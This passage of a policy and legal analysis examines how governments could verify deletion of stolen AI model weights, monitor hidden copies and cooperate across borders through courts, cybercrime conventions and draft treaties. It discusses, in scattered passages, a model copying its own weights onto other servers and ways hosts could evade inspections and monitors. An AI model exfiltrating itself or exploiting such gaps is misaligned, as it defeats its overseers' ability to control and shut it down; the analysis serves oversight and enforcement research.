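For just 100 bits, the chance is less than one in 10^30. Kimi K3's weights take up more than 12 trillion bits.

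Sending enough data to fill a large system takes time. At 10 gigabits a second over a single link, 30 terabytes would take almost seven hours and 10 petabytes about three months. A protocol that Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs published in 2011 avoids most of this traffic. The verifier sends only a short random value, from which the device must calculate the data that fill its memory.

All these protocols are vulnerable when the device being tested can get help from another machine. Bursuc and colleagues explain that a device can defeat a protocol that assumes isolation by passing the calculation to a second machine. They designed three protocols that remain secure against such help, provided that the link between the machines is relatively slow. Links between servers in a data centre are very fast, so inspectors should still unplug the network cables.

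A correct answer shows that one device held only the inspector's data at one moment, but it doesn't rule out copies on other devices. The owner could move the weights to a second machine before the test and copy them back afterwards. The test also misses any memory the inspector doesn't know about, such as an extra drive hidden in the case. The test is therefore most useful soon after a freeze, when the logs can show that nothing has left the server.

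### Wiping and destroying drives

Inspectors can instead watch the staff wipe each drive and check its serial number against the purchase records. Wiping is less reliable on flash drives, which often write new data to a fresh block and erase the old one later, so a file may survive in places that ordinary software can't read. According to *Security of IoT Device* (2022), the most reliable check is to read every physical block, but this takes far too much time and money to recommend.

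Shredding the drives avoids the problem. The drives in an AI server cost much less than its processors, so a court could order the drives destroyed and let the owner keep the rest of the server. Neither wiping nor shredding needs new technology, since companies routinely do both when they retire equipment. But an inspector can only confirm that the drives the owner handed over were wiped or shredded.

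The owner may also need to retrieve lawful data first, such as customer records, and could hide the weights among them. Limiting how much data the owner can take would help. With a limit of 50 gigabytes, for example, a model of more than a terabyte wouldn't fit, even after heavy compression.

### Watching for continued use

A host might pass an inspection and then run another copy elsewhere. Much research on monitoring AI is about how new models are trained, but *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that once dangerous systems exist, governments would need to focus on who runs them. The same applies to a stolen model, because it has already been trained.

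In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six ways to check how states use large computing clusters: security features in chips, taps on the data that chips exchange, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence work. They judge that the methods that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. States could probably get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

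*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device that would record a hash of everything entering or leaving a data centre. An auditor could later pick some of these records at random, and the operator would send the original data to a secure facility. The facility would re-run the declared model on the same questions and compare its answers with the originals. If the operator had secretly used a forbidden model, the answers would usually differ.

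The auditor doesn't need to check every record. If a share p of the records is false and the auditor checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With 3,200 checks, an auditor has a 96 per cent chance of catching an operator who misreports one record in a thousand.

When a verifier re-ran a model and got different answers, the operator used to be able to blame small differences in how chips do arithmetic. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) finds that modern software reproduces answers bit for bit, provided the verifier knows the key factors that affect the calculation.

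Cankaya and colleagues have published only a design, though they think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. The taps would monitor only what crosses the site's boundary, so they would miss a model whose results never left through the monitored cables. The design does not cover undeclared data centres.

The electric current that chips draw is another possible source of evidence. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports that a program could use it to tell training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for families of models it had not seen. This distinction does not show whether a removal order has been followed, because a stolen model answering customers may draw much the same current as a lawful one. The paper also considers monitors that record what declared work looks like and flag anything different. Such a monitor might detect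 a change of model if the two differed enough in size or design.

The small amount of hardware needed is the greater difficulty. Baker and colleagues deal with thousands of chips running for months, whereas Kimi K3 can run on a single server with eight. Scher and Thiergart put the power draw of 100,000 Nvidia H100 processors at about 130 megawatts. At that rate, eight would draw roughly 10 kilowatts, about as much as a home charger for an electric car, though newer chips need more. Satellites could not detect such a small load. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) say in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that even large sites can be hidden, for example by building them underground and releasing their heat into a large body of water.

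A tip from an insider may be the best way to find a small hidden copy. Wasil, Reed and colleagues suggest paying whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does, giving them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. Three people received $83 million for exposing Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money, for which the bank paid $415 million. A similar reward might persuade an engineer to report a copy that no sensor would find.

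### Chips that report their location or need a licence

Several servers in known places could help to show where a chip is by sending it signals and timing its replies. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond can't be more than about 100 kilometres from that server. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer.

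The chip signs each reply with its own secret key, so anyone who extracts the key can have a different machine answer in its place. Some current chips, including the H100, have such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it is secure against the most capable states. A location report also doesn't show what the chip is running. After a removal, it would mainly help officials notice if chips from the site had moved somewhere unregistered.

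Licensing the chips would give officials more power over them. Each licence would allow one specific chip a set amount of computation or running time, after which the chip would need a new licence signed by a regulator to keep running. The operator could deliver the licence on a physical drive, so the chip would not have to be online. If a data centre refused to delete a model, the regulator could refuse to renew the licences for its chips.

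That would also stop all lawful work on those chips, and whoever signed the licences could switch off another country's data centres. European governments, already alarmed by the American letter to Anthropic, would probably object to a regulator in Washington having that power. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of a verification tool for enforcement.

Trust in the hardware remains a problem. A 2026 survey by Ilhan and others, cited by Cankaya and colleagues, found that no single technique for checking whether a chip was tampered with during design or manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected location checks based on response times to take two to four years, which means between late 2026 and late 2028.

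The table gives their 2024 ratings for feasibility and development time, with the main limits or later findings.

| Check | Rating in 2024 | Main limit or later finding |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count the chips | High, under 1 year | Needs access to the site |
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | High, under 1 year | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Joint monitoring of gates and perimeter | High, under 2 years | A drive is easier to smuggle out than a rack of chips |
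| Sensors for power use and traffic | High, 1–3 years | Current can distinguish training from other work, but may not identify a model |
| Re-running of declared work | Medium, 1–5 years | Exact replay of a model's answers demonstrated in 2026 |
| Location from response times | High, 2–4 years | Someone may extract the chip's key |
| Licences on existing chips | Medium, 1–3 years | Very unlikely to withstand a state without physical monitoring as well |

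### Keeping weights in registered data centres

Removal would be much easier if officials knew where every copy was. Scher and Thiergart suggest confining a model's weights to the data centre where it was trained, or to a few others on a register. If a court ordered a shutdown, officials could use the register to find the sites to clear. The taps that Cankaya and colleagues propose could help, since terabytes of weights leaving over the network would have to pass through them.

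Scher and Thiergart rated confinement as moderately feasible and thought it would take one to five years. It requires security good enough to stop insiders, including people working for the country where the data centre is. The leading American companies' reported security ratings suggest that they do not yet have it. Confinement would also be expensive for companies that serve customers from many regions, and it would prevent companies from selling models for customers to run on their own premises.

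A company could instead encrypt the weights so that only approved chips could decrypt them, though those chips may not be secure enough. A more speculative idea is to run one small part of the model in a monitored central data centre and the rest anywhere, so that a thief who copied the rest would have an incomplete model. This would work only if the missing part were very difficult to reproduce, and the model would need a connection to the centre for every answer.

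A developer who adopted such measures early would have fewer places from which to lose a copy.

### What can be verified

The shutdown of a public service is the easiest kind to verify. The claimant can try to use the service, and can ask similar services the fingerprint questions to check whether the model has returned under another name. The claimant can do this in minutes without the host state's help, but these checks can't detect private use.

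Checking that no copy of the model remains at a site takes longer and requires access. Inspectors need a complete list of the machines and drives, logs from the moment of the freeze, and either proofs of erasure or the shredded drives. The result could be quite convincing if the owner cooperates, but if the government is hostile, how convincing it is depends on how freely the inspectors can move around.

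Nobody can verify that every copy of a model is gone, because a drive holding a copy can sit in a safe for years, using no power and sending no signals. A host state can honestly certify only that the service has stopped and that the named sites held no copy on the day of the inspection. It could also promise to act again if another copy is found.

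## National authorities and the legal channels between them

An official can order a customer's servers paused or a company's drives destroyed only if the host state's law grants that power. A request from abroad doesn't grant it. Most countries can already seize computers in a criminal case, and many will do so for a foreign prosecutor. Powers over AI models themselves are newer, and in the EU, the United States, Britain and China, no such power appears to be triggered by a foreign government's request.

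### The EU's power to recall a model

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. Under Article 93 it may request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act defines "recall" only for AI systems, the products that companies build on models. The definition covers getting a system returned to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use, which is close to what a treaty would need.

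The EU AI Act covers providers that put models on the EU market wherever they are based, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) note in *Regulating AI Agents*. But it is poorly suited to dealing with theft, because a provider is someone who develops a model or has it developed, and a thief has done neither. A company that runs stolen weights only for its own staff may also not have put anything on the market.

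A foreign government can't start the procedure. The Commission's AI Office can act on its own findings, on an alert from a panel of independent scientists, or on a complaint from a company that builds on the model. Officials in Seoul, for example, could send the Office evidence, but with no guarantee that it would act. They might not know whom to contact, because national market surveillance authorities share enforcement of the Act with the AI Office. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that AI agents complicate this division of responsibility and could delay intervention.

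The Act also tries to prevent theft. Providers of the most capable models must protect them and the hardware they run on, and the Act's preamble mentions theft and accidental leaks. Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice from July 2025. The code treats a model that copies out its own weights as an insider threat. Signatories must report the loss of weights to the AI Office within five days of learning of it, by which time a thief could have made hundreds of copies.

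### American powers, including orders to delete models

Among the American powers, the ordinary criminal ones are best suited to foreign requests. Under a 2009 law, a federal prosecutor can ask a judge for a search warrant to help a foreign investigation. FBI agents could then seize a server in Virginia for a prosecutor in Seoul. The warrant is for collecting evidence, so it doesn't settle whether anyone must delete the AI system's weights afterwards.

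The United States uses export controls, as the Commerce Department did against Anthropic, and Treasury sanctions according to its own view of its interests. Both can work abroad without a treaty if the target relies on an American company. Chavez gives the example of Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, who reportedly lost access to his Microsoft-hosted email after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft told the British Parliament that the court had decided to disconnect him, but later corrected this testimony after reports that Microsoft had warned the court to cut him off or lose the service entirely. Similarly, if a company abroad ran stolen weights on servers rented from an American provider, the United States could sanction the company, and the provider would have to stop serving it.

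The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities gather evidence by requiring an American provider to hand over data that it holds abroad, and the United States has agreements with Britain and Australia on such demands. This could reveal who rented a server and when. But a provider that hands over a copy of the data doesn't have to delete the original, and if only the customer holds the encryption key, the provider can produce only encrypted files.

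The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has made companies delete models. In 2021 it accused Everalbum, the company behind a photo storage app, of misleading users about face recognition and keeping the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. In the settlement, Everalbum agreed to delete those photos and the models it had developed with users' photos, and to confirm this in a sworn statement. A year later WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, paid $1.5 million and agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data that its app Kurbo had collected from children without their parents' permission.

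Lawyers use the term "algorithmic disgorgement" for making a company delete a model because it was built on data the company had no right to use. The argument for deleting a model distilled from stolen weights is similar. Courts have hardly tested the remedy because the companies that faced it settled. Their models were also tiny compared with a frontier model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may help a foreign agency investigate deceptive business practices if the agency asks in writing, but the agency can't make the FTC order a deletion.

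The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, was still in the very early stages in September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. In October three American agencies published ten practices for responding when an AI agent takes significant actions without being instructed to. The law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) describes them as voluntary.

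### Britain's argument over an off switch

The UK government acknowledged in a policy paper that it had no legal power to direct the companies affected by a serious cyber incident. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let ministers order a regulated company to take specific, proportionate action against a threat to national security. The government also wanted the power to direct regulators, for example by requiring them to tighten their guidance to their sectors.

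Some members of Parliament wanted an explicit shutdown power. Alex Sobel's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), an amendment to the bill, would let ministers order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system in it. Ministers would need reasonable grounds to believe that the AI had helped to compromise important computer networks and that this posed a catastrophic risk. Data centre operators would have to install the equipment needed to carry out an order, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular exercises. The minister would have to explain an order to Parliament within seven days. If officials turned systems off themselves, the operator could ask the High Court for relief, including compensation.

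Eleven other MPs supported the amendment, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued that Britain isn't truly sovereign over AI if it can't shut down a threat within its own borders. Lord Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the House of Lords in September. Mark Boost, the head of a British cloud company, welcomed the idea in ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, but pointed out that foreign companies and governments could still switch off services that Britain depends on.

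The UK government rejected the off switch that month. It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the same system remained available or was developed elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report.

That objection is fair for a model anyone can download, but much weaker if the only stolen copy is in a British data centre. Even so, Sobel's amendment would not have applied to many thefts, because it covered only AI systems available to essential services or to a substantial number of people in Britain. A thief who ran the model privately would have been outside its scope. It also had no provisions on requests from abroad.

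The government did not back Sobel's separate bill to ban superintelligent AI either. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government was exploring narrower measures on national security. In October it announced that the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute were working on how to respond to incidents involving autonomous agents, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). A week later the government proposed a new clause on AI for the bill.

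Commentators differ on how far the clause goes. Smith, in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), says it gives ministers very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world and to penalise those that don't comply. Miller, in *Cyber security*, thinks it does too little. He describes a power to gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, and says the minister couldn't give MPs an example of what it would capture. Neither mentions a power to switch a model off.

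Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government would restrict international information sharing under the bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). Japan, South Korea and Singapore would have to use slower routes. In a criminal case, any of the three can still ask Britain for evidence, and a British court can order a search under a 2003 law.

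### China

China's internet regulator can order a company to suspend an AI service that breaks its rules, but foreign governments have no right to demand a suspension. A 2018 law governs foreign requests for help in criminal cases. Under it, Chinese authorities may search premises and seize or freeze property for another state once the responsible ministry and the relevant justice body have approved the request. The law also forbids companies in China to assist foreign criminal proceedings without approval, so a Chinese cloud company would need approval before sending its logs to the FBI for a criminal case.

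The United States and China have had an agreement on legal assistance in criminal cases since 2001. They therefore have a formal channel for handling a dispute over stolen model weights, and they seem the two countries most likely to have one.

| Power | What it can achieve | Can a foreign request trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model on the EU market | No, but a foreign government can supply evidence |
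| US search warrants | Seizure of servers and data as evidence | Yes, through the Justice Department |
| US export controls and sanctions | Loss of American technology and services | No |
| FTC orders | Deletion of models built on unlawfully obtained data | No, but the FTC may help a foreign agency investigate |
| UK court warrants | Seizure of evidence | Yes |
| UK off switch (rejected) | Shutdown of a data centre or an AI system in it | No |
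| China's AI service rules | Suspension of a service | No |
| China's 2018 law on criminal assistance | Search, seizure or freezing of property | Yes, if Chinese authorities approve |

### What the cybercrime conventions offer

The Budapest Convention had 78 parties in February 2025, including the United States and nearly every European country, according to *Jurisdictional Creep* (Scher-Zagier, 2025). Neither China nor Russia has joined.

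Article 19 requires each party to give its authorities the power to search computers, seize data, and make data inaccessible or remove them from a system. According to the convention's official explanatory report, removed data continue to exist, and the suspect may get them back after the investigation. The police could therefore withhold the weights from the suspect during a case, but a court would need another legal basis, such as a confiscation order, to destroy them.

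Article 29 of the convention also lets one country ask another to preserve computer data quickly, before sending a full request. The host state must then keep the data for at least 60 days and normally can't refuse on the grounds that the conduct isn't a crime under its own law. Each country has a contact point available 24 hours a day.

Preservation orders protect evidence from being erased, but they do not stop a suspect from keeping a stolen model, which is the danger in these cases. According to the explanatory report, preserved data need not be frozen and people may go on using them, so a cloud company could comply fully with a preservation order while the stolen model stayed in use.

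To have the data seized, the state of origin must use mutual legal assistance, the formal procedure by which one state asks another to gather evidence or take legal measures. The host state may refuse if it thinks helping would harm its sovereignty, security or other essential interests. In 2014, the committee representing the convention's parties found that replies to such requests normally took 6 to 24 months.

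The United Nations adopted a convention against cybercrime in December 2024. Its powers to preserve and seize data and its network of contact points are similar to those in the Budapest Convention. China signed it in October 2025, but the United States was not among the first signatories. The convention needs 40 ratifications to take effect, and by late 2026 there was no clear sign that it had them. The Budapest Convention needed only five and still took more than two and a half years to take effect.

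Businesses and human rights groups attacked the UN convention, but Scher-Zagier concentrates on a provision that drew less attention, which lets a state claim jurisdiction over a crime committed anywhere in the world against one of its nationals. In Scher-Zagier's example, an American journalist reports that an American company has left Russian citizens' data exposed. If she changed planes in Istanbul, Russia could ask Turkey to arrest and extradite her. She could appeal to the convention's human rights clauses, but they may not be enforceable.

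A similar rule would be dangerous in a treaty on AI models. Frontier models have users almost everywhere, so nearly any government could say that a model had harmed one of its citizens and demand that another state seize it. Limiting claims to the state where people controlled the weights would avoid this.

### Court orders from abroad

A developer could also win a court order at home and try to enforce it in the host state, but this rarely works for deletion orders. English common law, for example, enforces foreign judgments for a fixed sum of money, but not foreign injunctions. The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention, which the EU and Britain apply, covers some non-monetary orders. It excludes intellectual property disputes and interim orders, such as an emergency freeze issued by a court in the state of origin.

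The developer would usually do better to sue in the host state. Under a 2016 EU directive, a court can provisionally forbid a company to use a stolen trade secret. If the owner wins, the court can order any electronic file containing the secret to be destroyed or delivered to the owner. That is very close to the return or deletion a treaty would provide, and a foreign developer can ask for it without any government's help. In extraordinary circumstances, an American federal court can have a stolen secret seized before the other side hears about the case, but it must hold a hearing within seven days. In urgent cases, a Chinese court must rule on an application for an interim order within 48 hours.

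These are probably the most useful remedies a developer has today. But the developer has to know whom to sue and persuade the judge that it took reasonable steps to keep the weights secret. They also do not help a government when a developer has exported its own model without a licence.

### How eight countries removed Emotet

Police have removed harmful software from computers in many countries at once, as they did with Emotet. Emotet spread through email attachments and let criminals install other malware on infected machines. Its operators controlled it through several hundred servers around the world.

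Authorities from the Netherlands, Germany, France, Lithuania, Canada, the United States, Britain and Ukraine worked together against it. Europol and Eurojust, the EU agencies for cooperation between police forces and between prosecutors, coordinated them. After about two years of preparation, the operation went as follows:

1. In January 2021 police took over the controlling servers in a coordinated action, and Ukrainian officers searched the homes of suspected operators.
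2. Police replaced the malware on some of the servers with a file of their own. Infected computers downloaded it automatically, and it cut them off from the criminals.
3. On 25 April the police file removed Emotet from those computers.

The US Justice Department estimated that Emotet had infected more than 1.6 million computers in roughly the nine months before the operation. The operation stopped it for about ten months, until criminals rebuilt it in November 2021 using another network of infected machines.

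Police could remove the Emotet malware remotely because every infected computer regularly contacted the controlling servers for updates. A file of stolen weights makes no such contact, so police would have to go to each server that held a copy. The owners of the infected computers were also victims who were glad to be rid of the malware, unlike someone who has stolen a model.

The closest parallel would be a model that had copied itself onto hacked machines, whose owners would want it removed. If its copies took instructions from one another, police might be able to use those communications, but they couldn't spend two years preparing.

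### A line between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for communicating with China about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due by November. Neither government appears to have published what counts as an incident, who answers messages or how quickly. There seems to be no later public agreement between them on stopping or returning a model.

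A channel of this kind could still prevent a misunderstanding. If an American model copied itself onto Chinese servers, Washington could warn Beijing that the copying wasn't a deliberate attack and explain how to recognise the files, though China would have no duty to act on the warning. The White House would first have to know about the incident. In October its Super Intelligence Force called on AI companies to disclose incidents immediately, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin.

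### One request, hour by hour

Suppose someone steals a model from a developer in country A and copies it to a rented server in country B. The two countries are on good terms and both belong to the Budapest Convention. The file is 1.5 terabytes, which takes 20 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit link. The times before the formal request are invented, but the order of events follows from the rules above.

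- **Friday, 22:00.** The developer's monitoring software reports a large transfer to an address in B.
- **23:30.** Engineers confirm that the file contained the weights and identify the cloud company that owns the address. The thief has had time to send four more copies elsewhere.
- **Saturday, 00:30.** The developer asks the cloud company to suspend the customer. Many companies' terms would allow it to, and the case might end there. But the night manager doesn't know whether the complaint is genuine or comes from a competitor, and asks for an official order.
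- **03:00.** Police in A open a criminal investigation, which they need before they can use the convention.
- **05:00.** A's contact point calls B's and emails a request that names the offence and the data.
- **09:00.** B orders the cloud company to preserve the customer's files. The company saves a copy, and the model keeps running.
- **The following week.** Prosecutors in A write a formal request for seizure, attach the evidence and have it translated.
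- **Six months later, or more.** B's authorities have checked the request, and a judge orders the police to seize the data. The weights go into an evidence store.
- **After the trial.** A court decides whether to destroy them.

The request stalls on Saturday morning because the order country B can issue quickly is a preservation order, which does not return the system or shut it down. It then stalls for months while officials process the formal request. Any copy in a third country, C, needs its own preservation order and formal request.

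B could act much faster if it chose to. Holding stolen data may be a crime under B's own law, in which case its police could open their own investigation and ask a local judge for a warrant on Saturday. The developer's lawyers could apply for an injunction on Monday. Neither step requires B to owe A a duty, so the outcome depends on how busy B's police are and how seriously they take the theft.

### What a power to freeze would change

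Governments already allow faster cross-border requests in money-laundering cases. An EU directive of 2015 requires each member state's financial intelligence unit, the office that receives reports of suspected money laundering, to have the power to suspend a suspicious transaction when another member state's unit asks. A treaty on AI models could likewise let one country's central authority ask another's to freeze a suspected copy at once. No existing proposal appears to include such a power.

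The freeze might last 72 hours. The cloud company would block outgoing traffic and pause the customer's machines, but leave every file intact. B would send nothing to A during that time, so A couldn't use a false claim to read a dissident's files. A judge in B would then have to extend the freeze or let it lapse. Sobel's amendment suggests how to prepare data centres, with a secure line to the authorities and regular exercises. It also provides for compensation if officials make a mistake.

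In the example, the developer could call A's central authority at 00:30 instead of waiting for the police to open a case. If each office took two hours, B's order would reach the cloud company at 04:30, six and a half hours after the theft. The thief could have sent out 19 copies by then, so the freeze might not contain the system. But the company's logs might show where the copies went, and A could ask those countries for freezes early that morning.

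Little evidence would be available at that hour. After the US government's order to Anthropic, Digital Watch's *Who gets to pull the plug on frontier AI?* (2026) noted that if the standard of proof is too weak, companies can't predict when they will lose access to a model, and if it is too strict, a dangerous model stays available for too long. Separate standards for freezing and deletion would ease this problem. Transfer logs and a matching file size could justify freezing a model for three days, while deletion would require a fingerprint match that a court had tested.

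A central authority could also act when a model had copied itself, because the freeze would not depend on finding an offender. Police contact points deal with crimes, and it isn't clear that they could open a file on a model that had acted alone.

If the copy is on a server belonging to B's intelligence service, B's central authority is unlikely to freeze it, because both bodies are part of the same government. A could then rely only on state-to-state pressure.

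## Writing the duty into a treaty and enforcing it against a state

If state B's own intelligence service has the stolen copy, state A's protest carries more weight when B has promised in a treaty to give up such copies. Governments could write that promise into a separate convention, a protocol to a broad AI convention, a clause in a treaty limiting AI development, or a bilateral agreement. The main published draft treaties don't appear to include such a promise, although some of their rules on chips, inspections and withdrawal would affect a model taken abroad.

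### Treaties that would limit AI development

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that thinks superintelligence (AI far smarter than people at every mental task) could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs of more than 10^24 computing operations and monitor those above 10^22. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24. Any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a declared data centre open to inspectors.

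The agreement is much more lenient towards existing models. Companies could keep running them and could train them further with up to 10^23 operations. Scher and colleagues estimated that 50 to 100 models had taken more than 10^24 operations to train by mid-2025. They thought it feasible to prevent large modifications to such models but not to stop people from using them, because the weights of many are public.

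A thief could therefore run a stolen frontier model in a declared data centre without breaking the training limits, if the model was older than the agreement. Inspectors would check whether the chips were training something new, and would have no reason to ask who owned the old model. The rule on chips might be more useful. By Nvidia's published speeds, the eight B300 processors that can run Kimi K3 equal about 18 H100s, so even that single server would have to be in a declared data centre. The rule would not cover a heavily compressed copy on a workstation.

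Two provisions restrict who may have a model's weights. Inspectors may not take storage devices or data out of a training facility, and when the coalition's technical body tests a model, other states may access it only if the owner agrees. These rules protect secrets during inspections but don't cover weights that a state obtained in some other way. The technical body could also demand copies of the models whose training it monitors, which would give thieves another target.

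A state that suspected a theft could request a challenge inspection, but it would need credible evidence of dangerous AI activities, and simply running a stolen model might not qualify. Every member of the executive council would also have to consent. The first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. Even if both agreed, the host would have 24 hours to allow the inspection, which would give the thief up to a day to copy the weights elsewhere.

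*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* has very similar rules but a different council. It appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The council would have 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. A majority could approve an inspection, so no state could block one on its own territory. That would work better in a dispute over a stolen model, but it might make the US and China less willing to sign. The draft has no clause on returning or deleting weights. Its writers say they aren't well versed in international law and offer the draft as an illustration.

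Both texts let members take "protective actions" when there is credible evidence that a state, member or not, is trying to build or deploy superintelligence in breach of the rules. These actions include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and, as a last resort, attacking AI hardware with military force. Except in emergencies, a member must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. The member must also publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop.

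Both texts also presume that anyone who develops AI beyond the training limits without authorisation is aiming at superintelligence. A state that retrained a stolen model with more than 10^23 operations could therefore face an attack, while a state that only ran the model probably couldn't, even though the developer loses control of the weights either way.

### Leaving with the model

Article XV of the draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lets a state withdraw on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Before it leaves, it must give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and it remains exposed to protective actions afterwards. The MIRI agreement has the same terms. The state must also cooperate in certifying that it can't deploy systems above the treaty's thresholds, which might cover a stolen frontier model.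 But the draft prevents deployment by taking away the chips, so the state could keep the model's weights on a drive until it got new chips.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a five-year term for such an agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If members couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could leave early with four months' notice. That is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, so members could respond if an outsider started to catch up.

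That notice period suits a limit on training, but it is too short for a duty to return models. If an AI case took as long as the average child abduction case, almost seven months, a host state could receive a request, give notice and leave the treaty before its court had ruled. A notice period of twelve months would be enough for the average case. It would be safer to add a clause that keeps the duty in force for any model that reached the state before its withdrawal took effect.

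The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the general rules for treaties, already preserves obligations that arose from carrying out a treaty before it ended. But a host state could argue that a request still pending when the treaty ended had not yet created an obligation.

Leaving out the withdrawal clause wouldn't guarantee that states stay in the treaty either. Finke notes that without the clause, the Vienna Convention allows withdrawal only if the parties intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. But North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it went on to build nuclear weapons even though many members don't recognise the withdrawal.

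### Protocols to a framework convention

A framework convention sets out general aims and institutions and leaves detailed duties to later agreements called protocols. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas argue that this may be the most workable form for a treaty on AI, but warn that many framework conventions have been ineffective. They recommend a hybrid that has a wide scope and sets specific duties on issues where states already agree.

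The return of stolen weights might suit a protocol to a broader AI convention, because states wouldn't have to agree on how dangerous AI is or how fast companies should develop it. The protocol could also use the convention's technical staff and register of models. The disadvantage is delay. Governments adopted the UN's climate convention in 1992, but the first protocol with binding emission cuts took effect only in 2005.

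*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals made since 2023. One framework convention, proposed by Cass-Beggs and others, lists nine possible protocols. Many of the proposals would require developers to protect their model weights from theft. Such a rule could prevent a theft, but it places no duty on the host state once the weights have arrived.

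Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would audit the most powerful models and their developers' security. The institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Someone who steals a finished model may not need to develop it further, so a treaty on return would also have to let the institutes stop a model from being run.

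### Choosing between the instruments

The table compares the four options as places to put a duty to return, delete or shut down models. Its assessments are inferences from the drafts and from the treaties on children and goods.

| Instrument | In its favour | Against it | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate convention | Narrow enough for states that disagree about AI in general | Has to build its own institutions, and non-members can become havens | Everything, from definitions to a power to freeze |
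| Protocol to a framework convention | Can share staff, funds and a model register | States must first agree on the convention | A detailed duty and deadlines |
| Clause in a treaty limiting AI development | Inspectors and chip registers would already exist | Depends on governments agreeing to halt frontier training | Rules on who may hold and run existing weights |
| Agreement between two countries | Fewest parties to satisfy | Doesn't cover copies in third countries | A way to add other states |

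Two-country agreements would soon become unwieldy, since the 30 countries in Gomes's count of suitable public clouds would need 435 of them to cover every pair. A single convention could cover all 30 countries, and states could join it one by one, as they did with the child abduction convention.

A separate convention seems the best choice for thefts by private people, because it requires the least from governments that disagree about much else. An agreement between the United States and China could deal sooner with models that copy themselves, since most frontier developers are in those two countries. It could be short and build on their existing channel for AI incidents.

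Some researchers doubt that governments will agree on any AI treaty soon. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Klein and Patrick expect non-binding agreements and declarations of principles to come first. A non-binding promise to help with stolen models would be quicker to negotiate than a treaty, but it wouldn't give a judge in the host state the power to order a model deleted.

### What international law already requires

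Even without a treaty, a state has some duties to other states. In October 1946 two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice ruled in *Corfu Channel* in 1949 that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships. The case is the leading authority for the rule that a state must not knowingly let people use its territory to violate other states' rights. Lawyers call this duty due diligence, and a state meets it by making a reasonable effort, even if that effort fails.

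If criminals in B used a stolen model to attack power stations in A, the rule would probably require B to try to stop them. A formal warning from A would make it hard for B to plead ignorance. The rule helps A much less if the criminals only keep the model or sell access to it, because the theft injures the developer, and A would have to show that B violates A's own rights as a state by leaving the copy where it is.

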